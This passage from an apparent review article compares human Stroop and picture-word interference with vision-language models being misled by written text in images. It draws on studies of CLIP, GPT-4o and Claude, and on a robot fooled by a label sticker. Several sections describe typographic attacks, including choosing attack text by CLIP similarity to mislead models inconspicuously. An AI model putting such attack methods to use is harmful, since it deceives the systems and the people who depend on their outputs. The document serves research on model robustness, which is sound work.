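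The most important omission for the comparison with vision-language models is that the network doesn't interpret the question. Cohen and colleagues assumed that another system had already interpreted the instruction, and they switched on the right unit themselves. Their account therefore explains how a person who knows that the ink matters can hold back the word, but not how the person comes to know this.

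Differences between people fit the idea that the answer depends on both the pathways and the control over them. Naber and colleagues recorded participants' brain responses to plain coloured rectangles and colourless words, with no conflict to resolve. The relative timing of these responses explained at least 40% of the variation in Stroop interference. In a second experiment, they used a visual illusion to measure how strongly visual stimuli suppress one another, and this measure also explained at least 40%. These are correlations in small groups, but they suggest that a large Stroop effect needn't mean poor control. People whose response to words peaked later showed more interference, which is hard to explain as a simple race between word and colour. Perhaps slower readers give words more attention.

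### Conflict as a signal for more control

In Cohen and colleagues' simulations, the strength of the instruction stays the same from trial to trial, whereas people adjust as they go. They show more interference on the first trial or two of a block than later in it, and after a mistake they slow down and become more accurate. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) proposes that conflict, defined as the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, signals the need to concentrate harder.

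With two competing responses, their measure of conflict is proportional to the product of the two activations. It is zero if only one response is active and greatest when both are fully active. Using support as activation in the worked example gives a conflict of 0 for a blue patch (1 × 0), 0.4 for RED in blue ink (1 × 0.4), and 2 for RED in blue ink with equal weights (1 × 2). Conflict is highest when the instruction has too little influence, so it can signal that the person needs more control.

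Botvinick and colleagues added a feedback loop to existing networks, including a later version of Cohen's. After each trial, the loop updates the strength of control, C:

C(next) = λ C(now) + (1 − λ)(αE + β)

Here E is the conflict on the trial that just ended, α and β are scaling constants, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly control changes. In the Stroop version, high conflict on one trial strengthens the instruction for the next, and low conflict lets it weaken.

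The loop produces conflict adaptation, a reduction in interference after a conflicting trial. Gratton, Coles and Donchin found this in 1992 with a flanker task, in which people identified the middle letter of rows such as SSHSS. After a conflicting row, people were faster on another conflicting row but slower on a congruent one. The same happens in the worked example. If conflict lowers the word's weight from 0.2 to 0.1, naming the ink of RED in blue takes 7.5 steps instead of 10, but naming the ink of BLUE in blue takes 5 instead of 4.3, because the word now helps less. A general increase in alertness would not explain this pattern, since it would presumably speed up both kinds of trial.

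People also show less Stroop interference when conflicting trials are common. Tzelgov, Henik and Berger (1992) raised the share of conflicting trials from 12.5% to 37.5%, kept congruent trials as common as conflicting ones, and made the rest neutral. A colour word therefore matched its ink half the time in every condition, but interference still fell as conflicting trials became more frequent. This makes it less likely that people are learning how well the word predicts the ink, as Logan and Zbrodoff's participants learned to use a word's position. The feedback loop reproduced this drop in interference too, with a value of λ that made control change much more slowly.

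Evidence from the brain supports the same conclusion. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, is more active on conflicting Stroop trials than on congruent ones. Botvinick and colleagues reasoned that if the region detects conflict, it should respond most when control is weak. Two of their brain-imaging studies supported this. The region was more active on conflicting Stroop trials when such trials were rare, and more active on conflicting flanker trials that followed a congruent trial than on those that followed another conflicting one. If the region's activity reflected how much control a person was exerting, it should have shown the opposite pattern.

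Conflict can show that a goal is too weak, but not that it is the wrong goal. In the worked example, someone who concentrates fully on reading the word by mistake gives the word a weight of 1 and the colour a weight of 0.2. The conflict is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as for someone who correctly names the ink. More control would make the person reading the word give the wrong answer more consistently.

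### Choosing a name for a picture

In Cohen and colleagues' network, each word has its own unit with no connection to words of similar meaning, so the network can't explain why "banana" written on a picture of an apple slows people more than "chair" does. Speech researchers have two main explanations for this effect, which differ on when the written word interferes.

One account is that words compete. Seeing an apple activates "apple" and, more weakly, the names of other fruit. A written "banana" further activates a name that the picture has already partly activated, so it is a stronger rival than "chair". Models differ on how a rival causes delay. *Early and Late Effects of Semantic Distractors on Electroencephalographic Responses* describes one type in which active words inhibit one another directly. In another, WEAVER++, the speaker can select a word only once its activation is sufficiently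 far above that of its rivals. Bürki and Madec explain that attention in WEAVER++ also boosts the picture's name and suppresses the written word, much like the task weights in the worked example.

The other account is response exclusion. On this view, a speaker selects a word once it is active enough, however active other words are, so other words don't slow the choice of "apple". The delay comes after the speaker has chosen the word. People automatically prepare a written word for speech, and it occupies an output buffer, which holds the next thing to say. They have to remove it before they can say the picture's name, as *When Wine and Apple Both Help the Production of Grapes* describes. Removal takes longer if the word seems like a suitable answer, and "banana" seems more suitable than "chair" when the task is to name a fruit.

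Several findings favour response exclusion:

- Rare words interfere more than common ones. Competition would lead one to expect the opposite or no difference, according to *Semantic gradients in picture-word interference tasks*. With a buffer, a common word could arrive earlier and be gone sooner.
- Only words from the same category as the object reliably cause semantic interference. Words with other links to it, such as names of its parts, tend to speed people up, although they should also be active rivals.
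- The effect reverses when people can't consciously see the word. *Processing different kinds of semantic relations in picture-word interference* reports an experiment by Finkbeiner and Caramazza in which related words slowed naming by 32 milliseconds when visible and sped it up by 32 when masked. Dhooge and Hartsuiker repeated it and found 15 milliseconds of slowing and 12 of speeding up.

The reversal is probably the hardest of these results to explain by competition. A masked word may activate related meanings without reaching the output buffer, which would leave only its helpful effect. The frequency result is weaker evidence against competition, which could explain it if a common word's activation has faded by the time the speaker chooses a name.

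Naming a picture of a cat makes people slower to name a dog later, even with other pictures in between. Response exclusion doesn't explain this delay by itself, because there is no written word to remove, so the finding favors competition. But the delay doesn't prove competition. Naming the cat might weaken the link between the meaning "dog" and its name, which would make the delay a result of learning.

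Researchers haven't settled this question, and the answer may depend on the task. *Different Loci of Semantic Interference in Picture Naming vs. Word-Picture Matching Tasks* points out that people don't need to retrieve a spoken name to judge whether a word matches a picture, so interference in matching may arise earlier, at the level of meaning. If so, how common a word is should affect naming but not matching, though earlier studies of this gave unclear results. CLIP compares images with candidate labels, which is closer to matching than to naming, so predicting its errors from picture-naming experiments alone would be risky.

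### Two ways to arrive at the wrong answer

In the worked example, the answer depends on strength multiplied by weight, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two is at fault. If a model answers "red" to RED in blue ink, its word pathway might be too strong, which corresponds to interference. Even with the correct weights of 0.2 for the word and 1 for the colour, a word of strength 6 has a support of 1.2 and beats the colour's 1. Alternatively, the model's task weights might be wrong, which corresponds to a failure to identify the authoritative cue. If the word has the same weight as the colour, a word of strength 2 wins by 2 to 1.

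| Test | Word pathway too strong | Task weights wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask clearly for the ink colour or object | Many errors remain | Most errors disappear |
| Make the word less legible | Errors fall steadily | Errors fall, or persist until the word is unreadable |
| Use a word related to the correct answer | More errors than with an unrelated word | Little difference |
| Look for the colour or object inside the model | Recoverable | Recoverable |

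A clear instruction is the best of these tests, but both success and failure can mislead. If the word's strength is 6 and an emphatic instruction lowers its weight from 0.2 to 0.1, its support falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the colour wins. Success is therefore strong evidence for wrong weights only if the original question was ambiguous. Failure does not rule out wrong weights. Cohen and colleagues wired their instruction units directly to the pathways, but a vision-language model might represent an instruction correctly and still have no effective way to apply it to the image. The weights would then be wrong, and rewording the instruction could not fix them.

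Making the word fainter helps under both explanations. A word of strength 6 with a weight of 0.2 loses to the colour once its strength falls by more than a sixth. A word of strength 2 with equal weights loses once its strength falls by more than half. Since nobody knows the real strengths in advance, a gradual improvement fits either case. A sudden improvement would be more informative, because if a model gives weight only to the text and none to the colour, even a very faint word should decide the answer as long as the model can read it.

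"Pear" written on an apple might mislead a model more often than "iPod" does for several reasons. The two fruit names may be competing, as they might in a person. If the question was "Which fruit is this?", "pear" is also a plausible answer and "iPod" isn't, so a model that selects between the image and the text would be more likely to select "pear". Apples also look more like pears than like iPods. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to ask a neutral question and check how often the model confuses the two objects when there is no text.

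Both explanations assume that the model encodes the colour or object, and researchers can test this by trying to recover it from the model's internal activations. If they can't recover it at any stage of processing, the model may never have encoded it, and neither a weaker word nor a clearer question would explain the error. If they can, the result doesn't show which explanation is right, because the colour has a strength of 1 in both versions of the example.

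## How often do the same conflicts mislead people and models?

A conflicting word misleads most models far more often than it misleads people. In one comparison, 54 models answered with the word on 38% of incongruent Stroop trials, compared with 4% for people. Large models come much closer to the human figure, and some leading models from 2024 and 2025 rarely report the word when they only have to name an object. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because none of the studies below gave people and models the same items.

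### Colour words without any ink

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight language models text versions of 13 psychological tasks, including the Stroop task, and compared the results with human records from earlier studies. The models, which anyone can download and run, come from 23 families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and have between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

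On each trial, these models were given a colour word and a label naming the ink colour, but no actual coloured ink. They had to answer with the label and ignore the word. The human figures come from 521 people who did an ordinary timed Stroop task for the Self-Regulation Ontology, a research project on self-control. Hou and colleagues took the order of trials from three of these participants' records.

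| | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on congruent trials | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Correct on incongruent trials | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Increase in errors with conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Incongruent trials answered with the word | 4.2% | 37.6% |

Intrusion errors make up about 84% of the models' errors on incongruent trials and 56% of people's, so general weakness at the task doesn't fully explain the models' errors. The models made more intrusion errors than people in all 23 families, and the average excess stays between 32 and 37 percentage points whichever family is left out.

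The excess is much smaller in large models. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters gave the word on about 13% of incongruent trials, 8.9 percentage points more than people did, and only four of the nine gave it more often than people. Conflict raised the large models' error rate by 4.3 points more than it raised people's, but the margin of uncertainty includes zero. Nine models are too few to establish a trend, though, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable effect of size across the whole set. They didn't test any closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

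Conflicts that don't involve colour words can also mislead models. In a text version of the flanker task, conflicting outer arrows raised the error rate by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. But most of the models did no better than guessing even when all the arrows agreed, so conflict could not lower their accuracy much. Among the 18 models that did better than guessing, conflict raised the error rate by 31.9 points more than it did in people. For the Stroop task, that difference was 34.8 points among the 51 models that passed the same check. Many of these models evidently have difficulty answering from one part of a text when another part suggests a different answer.

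Replacing the ink with a label also changes the conflict. The word and the label are both text in this experiment, so practice at reading can't favour the word as it does in people. A model that answers "red" when the word is RED and the label is blue has picked the wrong one of two words. That looks more like a mistake about which cue to follow than a strong habit overriding a weak one, although the result doesn't rule out the latter.

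There is also no neutral condition. A model that ignored the instruction and always repeated the word would get every congruent trial right, so the 92.6% doesn't show that the models understood the task.

### Coloured words in long lists

In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) used real colours. They showed images of word lists to two generative models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked them either to read the words or to name the ink colours. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in PNAS Nexus in June 2026.

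*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) describes five kinds of list: colour words in matching ink, colour words in conflicting ink, a mixture of the two, neutral office-related words, and strings of the letter X. The lists had up to 40 items. On short lists the models behaved much like people: they read words with high accuracy and named conflicting inks somewhat less accurately.

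The models' accuracy fell sharply on longer lists of conflicting words. The table combines figures from PNAS Nexus' press release, *AI fails classic attention test*, with the 20-word figures from TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. The last column shows accuracy multiplied by list length.

| Model | Words in the list | Inks named correctly | Average number correct |
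| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 91% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 57% | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 22% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 15% | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 76% | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | 24% | 9.6 |

GPT-4o named about five ink colors correctly on average, however long the list was. The simplest explanation is that it named the first few colors and then read out the rest of the words. A generative model's output depends on what it has already written, so reading out a few words could make it more likely to continue. The averages can't confirm this, because a mixture of perfect lists and completely wrong ones could produce the same numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit the explanation less well. It named fewer colors correctly on 40-word lists than on 20-word lists, so the extra words must also have worsened its answers earlier in the list or made it fail on more lists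 altogether.

According to Dolan, the models' accuracy was nearly perfect on strings of Xs, which have an ink colour and a position in the list but no competing answer. This is a good control, so the models didn't fail because they couldn't see the colours or keep their place. The article's abstract, available in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, also reports that accuracy stayed excellent on congruent lists and near-perfect for reading. The congruent result is weak evidence, since reading the words also gives the right answer.

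Dolan reports much lower accuracy on conflicting words, with 1% for GPT-4o on lists of 20 and 40 and 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on lists of 40. These figures probably come from the mixed lists. In the press release, accuracy is near 0% on the mismatched items in mixed lists, and 15% and 24% on lists in which every word conflicted. If so, the models did worse when some of the words matched their ink. People also show more interference when matching words are common, but their accuracy stays far above zero.

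None of these accounts describes human participants. TechRadar reports that people stay about 95% accurate even in tests lasting up to an hour, but that figure seems to come from earlier research. Stroop's students are a closer comparison. They named the ink colors of 100 conflicting words per sheet and left very few errors uncorrected, so a 40-word list is well within what people can do.

The press release also includes a conversation from January 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten conflicting words with no instructions. The model identified it as a Stroop test and listed each word with its colour, but got three of the ten colours wrong. One conversation is limited evidence, but here the model distinguished the words from their ink colours and still confused the two.

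### Do long lists reveal a limit of the architecture?

In their abstract, Patel and colleagues conclude from the collapse that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflict over long inputs. A transformer is the type of neural network behind all these models, and attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences each other part. They believe this mechanism lacks executive control, their term for cognitive control.

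When the study came out, many readers on Reddit objected that the models were out of date. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were leading models when the tests began, but newer ones had replaced them by June 2026. Patel and colleagues had also run a smaller test in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only "slight" improvements, according to TechRadar. The difficulty therefore lasted through at least one more generation of models. Those models are now more than a year old, and these results don't establish how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

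Even current results wouldn't establish a limit of the transformer architecture, because all the models tested are transformers and their accuracy differs greatly. On 20 conflicting words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 76% of the ink colors correctly and GPT-4o only 22%. Most of that difference must come from something other than the basic design, such as the training data or the resolution at which a model processes images. Further changes of that kind might let models handle well over 40 words before their accuracy collapses.

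Patel's reply, in an interview with Dolan, is more modest than the abstract: "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task." Patel said that with more training data, models could probably handle longer lists reliably, but this would be a task-specific skill, not a general form of control. Some of the models can also write and run a program to identify the colours, and they tend to get everything right when they do. Patel doesn't count this, or step-by-step reasoning, as passing the test. People could cheat in the same way by blurring their vision so they can't read the words.

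The comparison with blurred vision is fair for code, because a program that measures the colour of the pixels never reads the word and so has no conflict to resolve. But a model that reasons step by step and writes "the word is RED, the ink is blue" has read the word and still named the ink colour. This takes more computation, much as people take more time on conflicting trials. If step-by-step reasoning is excluded, people can still slow down on these trials, but models can't use their closest equivalent.

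Patel also argues that attention in a transformer can only reduce the word's influence, whereas human control inhibits it outright. This is hard to reconcile with Cohen and colleagues' network, in which the instruction only weakens the word's influence. The word also slows people down, which it wouldn't do if they inhibited it completely. A partial reduction is therefore enough for nearly perfect accuracy if it is large enough and lasts. The results on long lists suggest that the reduction doesn't last in these models. A printed word is no more distracting on a list of 40 than on a list of five, so the instruction more likely loses its influence as the list gets longer.

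### Objects with misleading notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of real photographs that pair objects with conflicting words. Nine people photographed everyday objects, indoors and outdoors, next to a sticky note with an unrelated word handwritten on it, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". The 1,162 photographs include 660 different objects and 206 different words or short phrases.

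Each photograph also has two edited versions. In one, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note, leaving a blank note beside the object. In the other, they put the same word back in a standard typeface. The blank note is the neutral condition, so any loss of accuracy relative to it must come from the writing and not from the paper or the scene.

They tested 99 contrastive models, including several versions of CLIP, by comparing each photograph with only two candidate texts, the object's name and the written word. Nearly all the models did very well with a blank note. The handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the typed word by 36. The words were unrelated to the objects and, unlike the "trash" and "meow" that Goh and colleagues used, were not selected for their effect on a model.

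Twelve generative models answered the question "What entity is depicted in the image?" by choosing between the same two options, in random order. The following table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct, blank note | Correct, handwritten word | Drop (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (contrastive) | 99.2% | 33.9% | 65.4 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (contrastive) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 17.8 |
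| LLaVA-Llama3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% | 58.6 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

Generative models with larger language models tend to be misled less by the note, though not consistently. LLaVA 1.6 does better than Llama 3.2 Vision even though it has little more than a third of the parameters, and the smallest Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, does slightly better than the one with 12 billion. Among the contrastive models, size makes no noticeable difference.

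All of the LLaVA models get their image information from the CLIP encoder in the table's first row. On its own, that encoder gives the right answer about a third of the time. When it is paired with a 34-billion-parameter language model, the answer is right 85% of the time. The encoder's output must therefore contain a good deal of information about the object that the smaller LLaVA models don't fully use, so a weak encoder can't be the only cause of their errors.

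The encoder still matters, but it is unclear how. Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted the notes better in their tests, and kept the language model and training the same. The new model was not clearly more resistant and was less accurate overall.

Training data makes a large difference to contrastive models. Ten models with the same architecture but different training sets ranged from 68% to 92% correct on the handwritten notes. A model trained on a large collection of web images with their captions got 88.7% right, but one trained only on the image-caption pairs in that collection that CLIP scored as a good match got 71.2%. CLIP probably gives high scores to images that contain the words of their own captions, so selecting by its scores would train the new model more heavily to treat written words as descriptions. This fits the idea that training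 on captions affects models in the way that years of reading affect people.

Two further findings suggest that a model must read a word well to be misled by it. Larger notes caused more errors, and so, in general, did dividing the image into smaller patches, which probably lets a model make out finer strokes. In children, too, interference first rises with reading skill and then falls. The large generative models may resemble that later stage, since in this study the ones that resisted the notes better also scored higher on separate tests of reading text in images.

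Westerhoff and colleagues compared the models only with one another, and there doesn't seem to be a published human baseline for photographs like these. People with enough time would presumably name almost every object correctly, since they can ignore the note, and even a word printed across a picture mostly just slows them down. So GPT-4o's drop of 2.7 points may already be close to the drop people would show, while the 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model's drop of 58.6 points is far larger.

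Published results on naming such objects also don't seem to cover the leading models of late 2026. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) found that false labels still changed many answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, but they asked the models whether an image was real or AI-generated.

### A robot that picks up the label

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested what happens when a robot acts on this kind of mistake. In a simulated home, a robot had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's route, closer to its starting point than the object was. A robot sent to fetch a cup, for example, would see the word "cup" before the cup itself.

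The robot's usual object detector doesn't respond to written words, so the researchers added CLIP to represent other robots that depend on models like it. CLIP computed the cosine similarity between the image of each detected object and the target's name, and anything that scored at least 0.28 counted as the target. In trials without a sticker, the right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the target's name scored about as high as the target, so no threshold could exclude the sticker and still accept the object.

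The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 runs (67.8%). In 37 of these it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife that was in front of the sticker. The robot also stored each identification in a map of the home. In several runs it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere, and then came back for it because of the stored label.

The 59 runs were selected from 1,199. Without a sticker, the robot completed the whole task in ten of them and failed only at putting the object down in the other 49. Iranmanesh and Liu excluded the rest because they couldn't have told whether the sticker or the robot's usual errors caused a failure. This is a sensible way to isolate the sticker's effect, but 67.8% is therefore the rate for runs this robot could otherwise manage, not an estimate for household robots in general. The researchers also warn against comparing it with the drop in accuracy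 in SCAM, which is based on classified images rather than completed actions.

The robot's mistake also differs from Stroop interference. When RED is printed in blue ink, the word and the ink suggest different colours. The robot selects a sticker instead of a cup because CLIP treats the word "cup" as evidence of a cup. The closest human equivalent would be bringing back a note that says "cup" when asked for a cup, which a person would do only as a joke. Response times in picture naming are therefore of little use for understanding this kind of error.

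### What error rates can't settle

GPT-4o's error rate varies widely with the test. It chose the written word for about 3% of the photographs in SCAM, but it got 9% of ink colors wrong on lists of five words and 85% wrong on lists of 40. Comparisons with people could use any of these rates and reach opposite conclusions.

Time is an even bigger problem. In an ordinary Stroop experiment, people can take longer to answer more accurately. The conflict affects them mainly by slowing their responses, which the 5.1-point increase in human errors in CogBattery leaves out, and Hou and colleagues have no equivalent measure for models. Most of the models couldn't take longer anyway. Of the 54, only three wrote out any reasoning before they answered, and the instructions in SCAM told generative models to reply with only a single letter. This is closer to forcing a person to press a key at once than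 to letting them answer when ready, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference in how strongly the word affects people and models. Estimating the size of that exaggeration would require human data at a range of deadlines.

In SCAM, the written word was always one of the two answer options. This probably produces more errors than an open question would, since people suffer the most interference from words that are possible answers. It also makes middling scores hard to interpret. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was wrong on 48% of the photographs. The word may have determined its answer on those 48%, or the model may have chosen at random on 96% and been right half the time. Only accuracy well below 50%, like that of the CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses, shows that a model favors the word over the object.

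Averages over models can hide an even more important difference, between models that sometimes give the written word and models that always do. The models in CogBattery gave the word on 37.6% of incongruent trials. That figure could arise if every model gave the word on about three trials in eight, or if about three models in eight gave it every time and the others never did. Interference would be expected to cause occasional errors in a model that is doing the intended task. A model that gives the word every time is more likely to be answering a different question than the experimenters intended.

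## Does the word's meaning matter to a model as it does to a person?

A written word slows people more when it is related to the picture than when it is unrelated. The meaning of a written word also affects CLIP's answers, but it isn't clear that related words mislead the model more than unrelated ones. Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in *Language-Biased Image Classification* and didn't find it. They concluded that CLIP does not represent the written word "dog" and a picture of a dog alike, but later measurements show that the two representations partly overlap.

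Comparing related and unrelated words is a better test than measuring the overall error rate, which can't show whether a word and a picture compete. A model that reports any text it can read, and names the object only when there is no text, would be misled equally often by "banana" and "chair" on photographs of apples, because it never compares the word with the fruit. People name the apple more slowly when the word is "banana", and according to Lemesle and colleagues, most theories assume that the word and the picture activate some of the same meanings. A model that also had more trouble with "banana" might combine words and pictures in a similar way. If "banana" gave it no more trouble than "chair", its errors would probably have a different cause from people's, even if it made the same number.

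### Broad and basic words on the same photographs

Lemesle and colleagues started with 274 photographs of subjects such as faces, animals, objects and scenes, from two sets that neuroscientists had used to study object recognition. They made 41,100 images by writing each of 150 words across the middle of every photograph. The letters were red with a white border, and small enough to leave most of the object visible. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named basic categories, such as "dog".

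CLIP classified the images twice, once with the 12 broad words as candidate labels and once with the 138 basic words. Lemesle and colleagues counted how often its answer differed from the one it gave for the same photograph without a word. That original answer didn't have to be correct, so these rates don't measure how often CLIP was wrong.

| Candidate labels | Word on the photograph | Answers that changed | Changed answers that matched the word |
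| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | Broad | 92.77% | 99.28% |
| Basic | Basic | 73.97% | 93.49% |
| Basic | Broad | 41.24% | 45.70% |
| Broad | Basic | 28.29% | 36.30% |

When the written word was one of the candidate labels, CLIP usually switched to it. CLIP probably switched away from broad labels more often because they fit a particular photograph less closely. Lemesle and colleagues found that the answers that changed tended to start with lower probabilities.

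When the word and the labels were at different levels, CLIP couldn't choose the written word, but many of its answers still changed. For these cases, the last column counts answers in the word's category, such as "animal" for a photograph with "dog" written on it. With broad labels, 36.30% of the changed answers matched the word's category, compared with about 9% if the changes had been spread evenly over the 11 other labels. CLIP must therefore respond to something about what the word means, as it did when dollar signs led it to answer "piggy bank" in Goh and colleagues' experiment.

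Many of the other changes may have nothing to do with meaning, because any red lettering across the middle of a photograph seems to disrupt classification to some extent. Lemesle and colleagues tested this with nonsense strings. The word "animal" changed CLIP's answer for 57.66% of the photographs. Two invented words that resemble it, "atipol" and "alipil", changed 26.64% and 28.46%, and the random string "mzwxnmsczp" changed 18.25%. Teker and colleagues later used scrambled colour words for a similar purpose.

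These figures can be used to estimate how much of the effect is disruption. With broad labels and basic words, 28.29% of answers changed, and 63.7% of those changes did not match the word, so about 18% of all answers changed to an unrelated label. The same calculation for basic labels and broad words gives about 22%. Both figures are close to the rates for nonsense strings. The remaining changes, about 10% and 19% of all answers, are more likely to reflect the word's meaning. The estimate is approximate because Lemesle and colleagues give one rate for each nonsense string, not a separate rate for each set of labels.

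### Testing whether related words do more damage

A word's meaning can affect which wrong answer CLIP gives even if related words are no more disruptive than unrelated ones. To test whether related words are more disruptive, Lemesle and colleagues measured how closely each word was related to each photograph. They used Word2Vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in text. For each image, they calculated the cosine similarity between the list for the written word and the list for the label CLIP had given the photograph without that word.

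Words closer in meaning to the original label did not appear to mislead CLIP more. In all four conditions, the distribution of similarity in meaning between word and label was similar for images where CLIP's answer changed and images where it stayed the same. Similarity in spelling made no clear difference either. The result for meaning also held for five other CLIP image encoders and several other wordings of the candidate texts.

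Lemesle and colleagues then compared the embeddings of 156 of the photographs. They calculated how dissimilar each pair of embeddings was and arranged the results in a grid. When the photographs had no words on them, those of the same kind of thing formed visible blocks in the grid, because CLIP represented faces like other faces and scenes like other scenes. VGG-19 and ResNet-152, two image classifiers trained without language, showed similar blocks.

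Lemesle and colleagues expected that if CLIP represented the word "animal" like a picture of an animal, the word would affect some kinds of photograph more than others. Writing "animal" on every photograph made all the embeddings more alike, but the blocks in the similarity grid remained. Writing "person" produced much the same grid. When they compared the photographs with writing to those without, they found that the word "animal" did not bring photographs closer to the plain animal photographs in particular.

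They concluded that CLIP recognises a written word as a word and can match it with a label, but doesn't link it to a meaning shared with pictures. On this view, when a photograph has a word on it, CLIP represents the word and the rest of the picture separately, and the representation of the word is usually stronger.

### Why the result doesn't settle the question

No people saw these images, so the comparison with humans depends on experiments that used other pictures, words and tasks. These differences matter because a related word shouldn't always do harm. If the task is to give the broad category of a photographed cat, the word "dog" is closely related but also supports the correct answer, "animal". In that case, a shared representation should produce fewer changes with related words, but Lemesle and colleagues expected more in every condition.

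Only the condition with basic words and basic labels closely resembles the experiments in which the word "banana" slows people naming an apple. The condition with broad words and broad labels also has a ceiling problem, because almost 93% of answers change, which leaves little room for related words to change more.

A count of changed answers is also a poor substitute for response times, because it doesn't measure the size of each word's effect, as a delay does. In the apple example, which used invented cosines, the sign raised the score for "iPod" by 0.08, and "iPod" won by 0.03. Pears look somewhat like apples, so "pear" might start at 0.25. If a sign reading "pear" added the same 0.08, "pear" would rise to 0.33 and win by 0.06. Each sign counts as one changed answer, but comparing the scores would show that the related word won by twice as much.

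Word2Vec also doesn't measure quite the right relation. It gives high similarity to words that appear in similar contexts, whether or not they name the same kind of thing. Words that are merely associated with a picture, like "cheese" with a mouse, cause people no extra interference, so including them would weaken any effect. Most of the 138 basic words are also unrelated to any given photograph, so an effect limited to a few closely related words would barely show in the overall distributions.

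In CLIP, a related word might both compete with the correct label and support it, and the two effects could largely cancel out. If "pear" written on a picture of an apple makes the image's embedding more fruit-like, it may raise the score for "apple" as well as for "pear". Something similar may explain why masked related words speed up naming in people.

The grids are less informative than they seem, for a mathematical reason. Suppose that writing "animal" on a photograph adds roughly the same vector v to its embedding, whatever the photograph shows. For two photographs with embeddings x and y, the difference is then

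(x + v) − (y + v) = x − y

The word cancels out and the blocks remain, even if v points straight towards the animal photographs. Cosine similarity doesn't depend only on this difference, so a shared meaning should have some effect, but it could be too small to see in a plot. The comparison between photographs with and without writing is better evidence, because v doesn't cancel there. But Lemesle and colleagues judged that comparison from plots too, and the much larger change that any writing causes could easily hide a small shift towards animals.

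All the encoders they tested also belong to the original CLIP family from 2021, so the results can't show how a generative model with a large language model attached would respond to related words.

### Choosing words by how well they fit the image

A later result seems to contradict the finding that relatedness makes no difference. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) studied how an attacker could inconspicuously mislead a model on a set of images. They planned the attacks using CLIP's measure of the similarity between the attack text and the image. On ImageNet photographs, this raised the success rate against CLIP by 21% over random methods that ignored the particular image. CLIP's similarities were also useful for attacks on InstructBLIP, a generative model.

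The most likely explanation is that a word works better on an image it already partly fits because its label starts with a higher score. Lemesle and colleagues found that less confident answers changed more often, which is consistent with this, since a smaller increase in the wrong answer's score is enough to overtake a right answer with only a small lead.

But Lemesle and colleagues measured a different similarity, between the written word and the photograph's original label. CLIP's similarity compares a text with the image itself, so it depends heavily on what the object looks like. The label "tennis ball" might fit a photograph of a green apple rather well because both are round and greenish, while "banana" might fit it less well despite being closer in meaning to "apple". A written word could therefore change the model's answer because the word already partly matched the object's appearance,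 without any competition between related meanings.

The 21% gain is therefore compatible with the 2022 result. The gain shows that the match between word and image matters to an attacker, while the 2022 study found no effect of the relation between two words.

### Is a written "dog" anything like a picture of a dog?

The claim that CLIP represents words and pictures separately is easier to test directly. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) made an image of each category's name on a white background. They then used CLIP's image encoder, without the text encoder, to match photographs with these images of words. If the encoder represented words and pictures in unrelated ways, the matches should be no better than chance.

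When the model matched each photograph to the closest picture of a word, it was correct for 10.58% of photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 15.58% of photographs from 365 kinds of place. Chance would give about 0.1% and 0.3%. With text labels instead of pictures of words, the same model got 56.72% and 37.25%. The embedding of a picture of a word thus contains some information about the thing the word names, though much less than the embedding of the corresponding text label.

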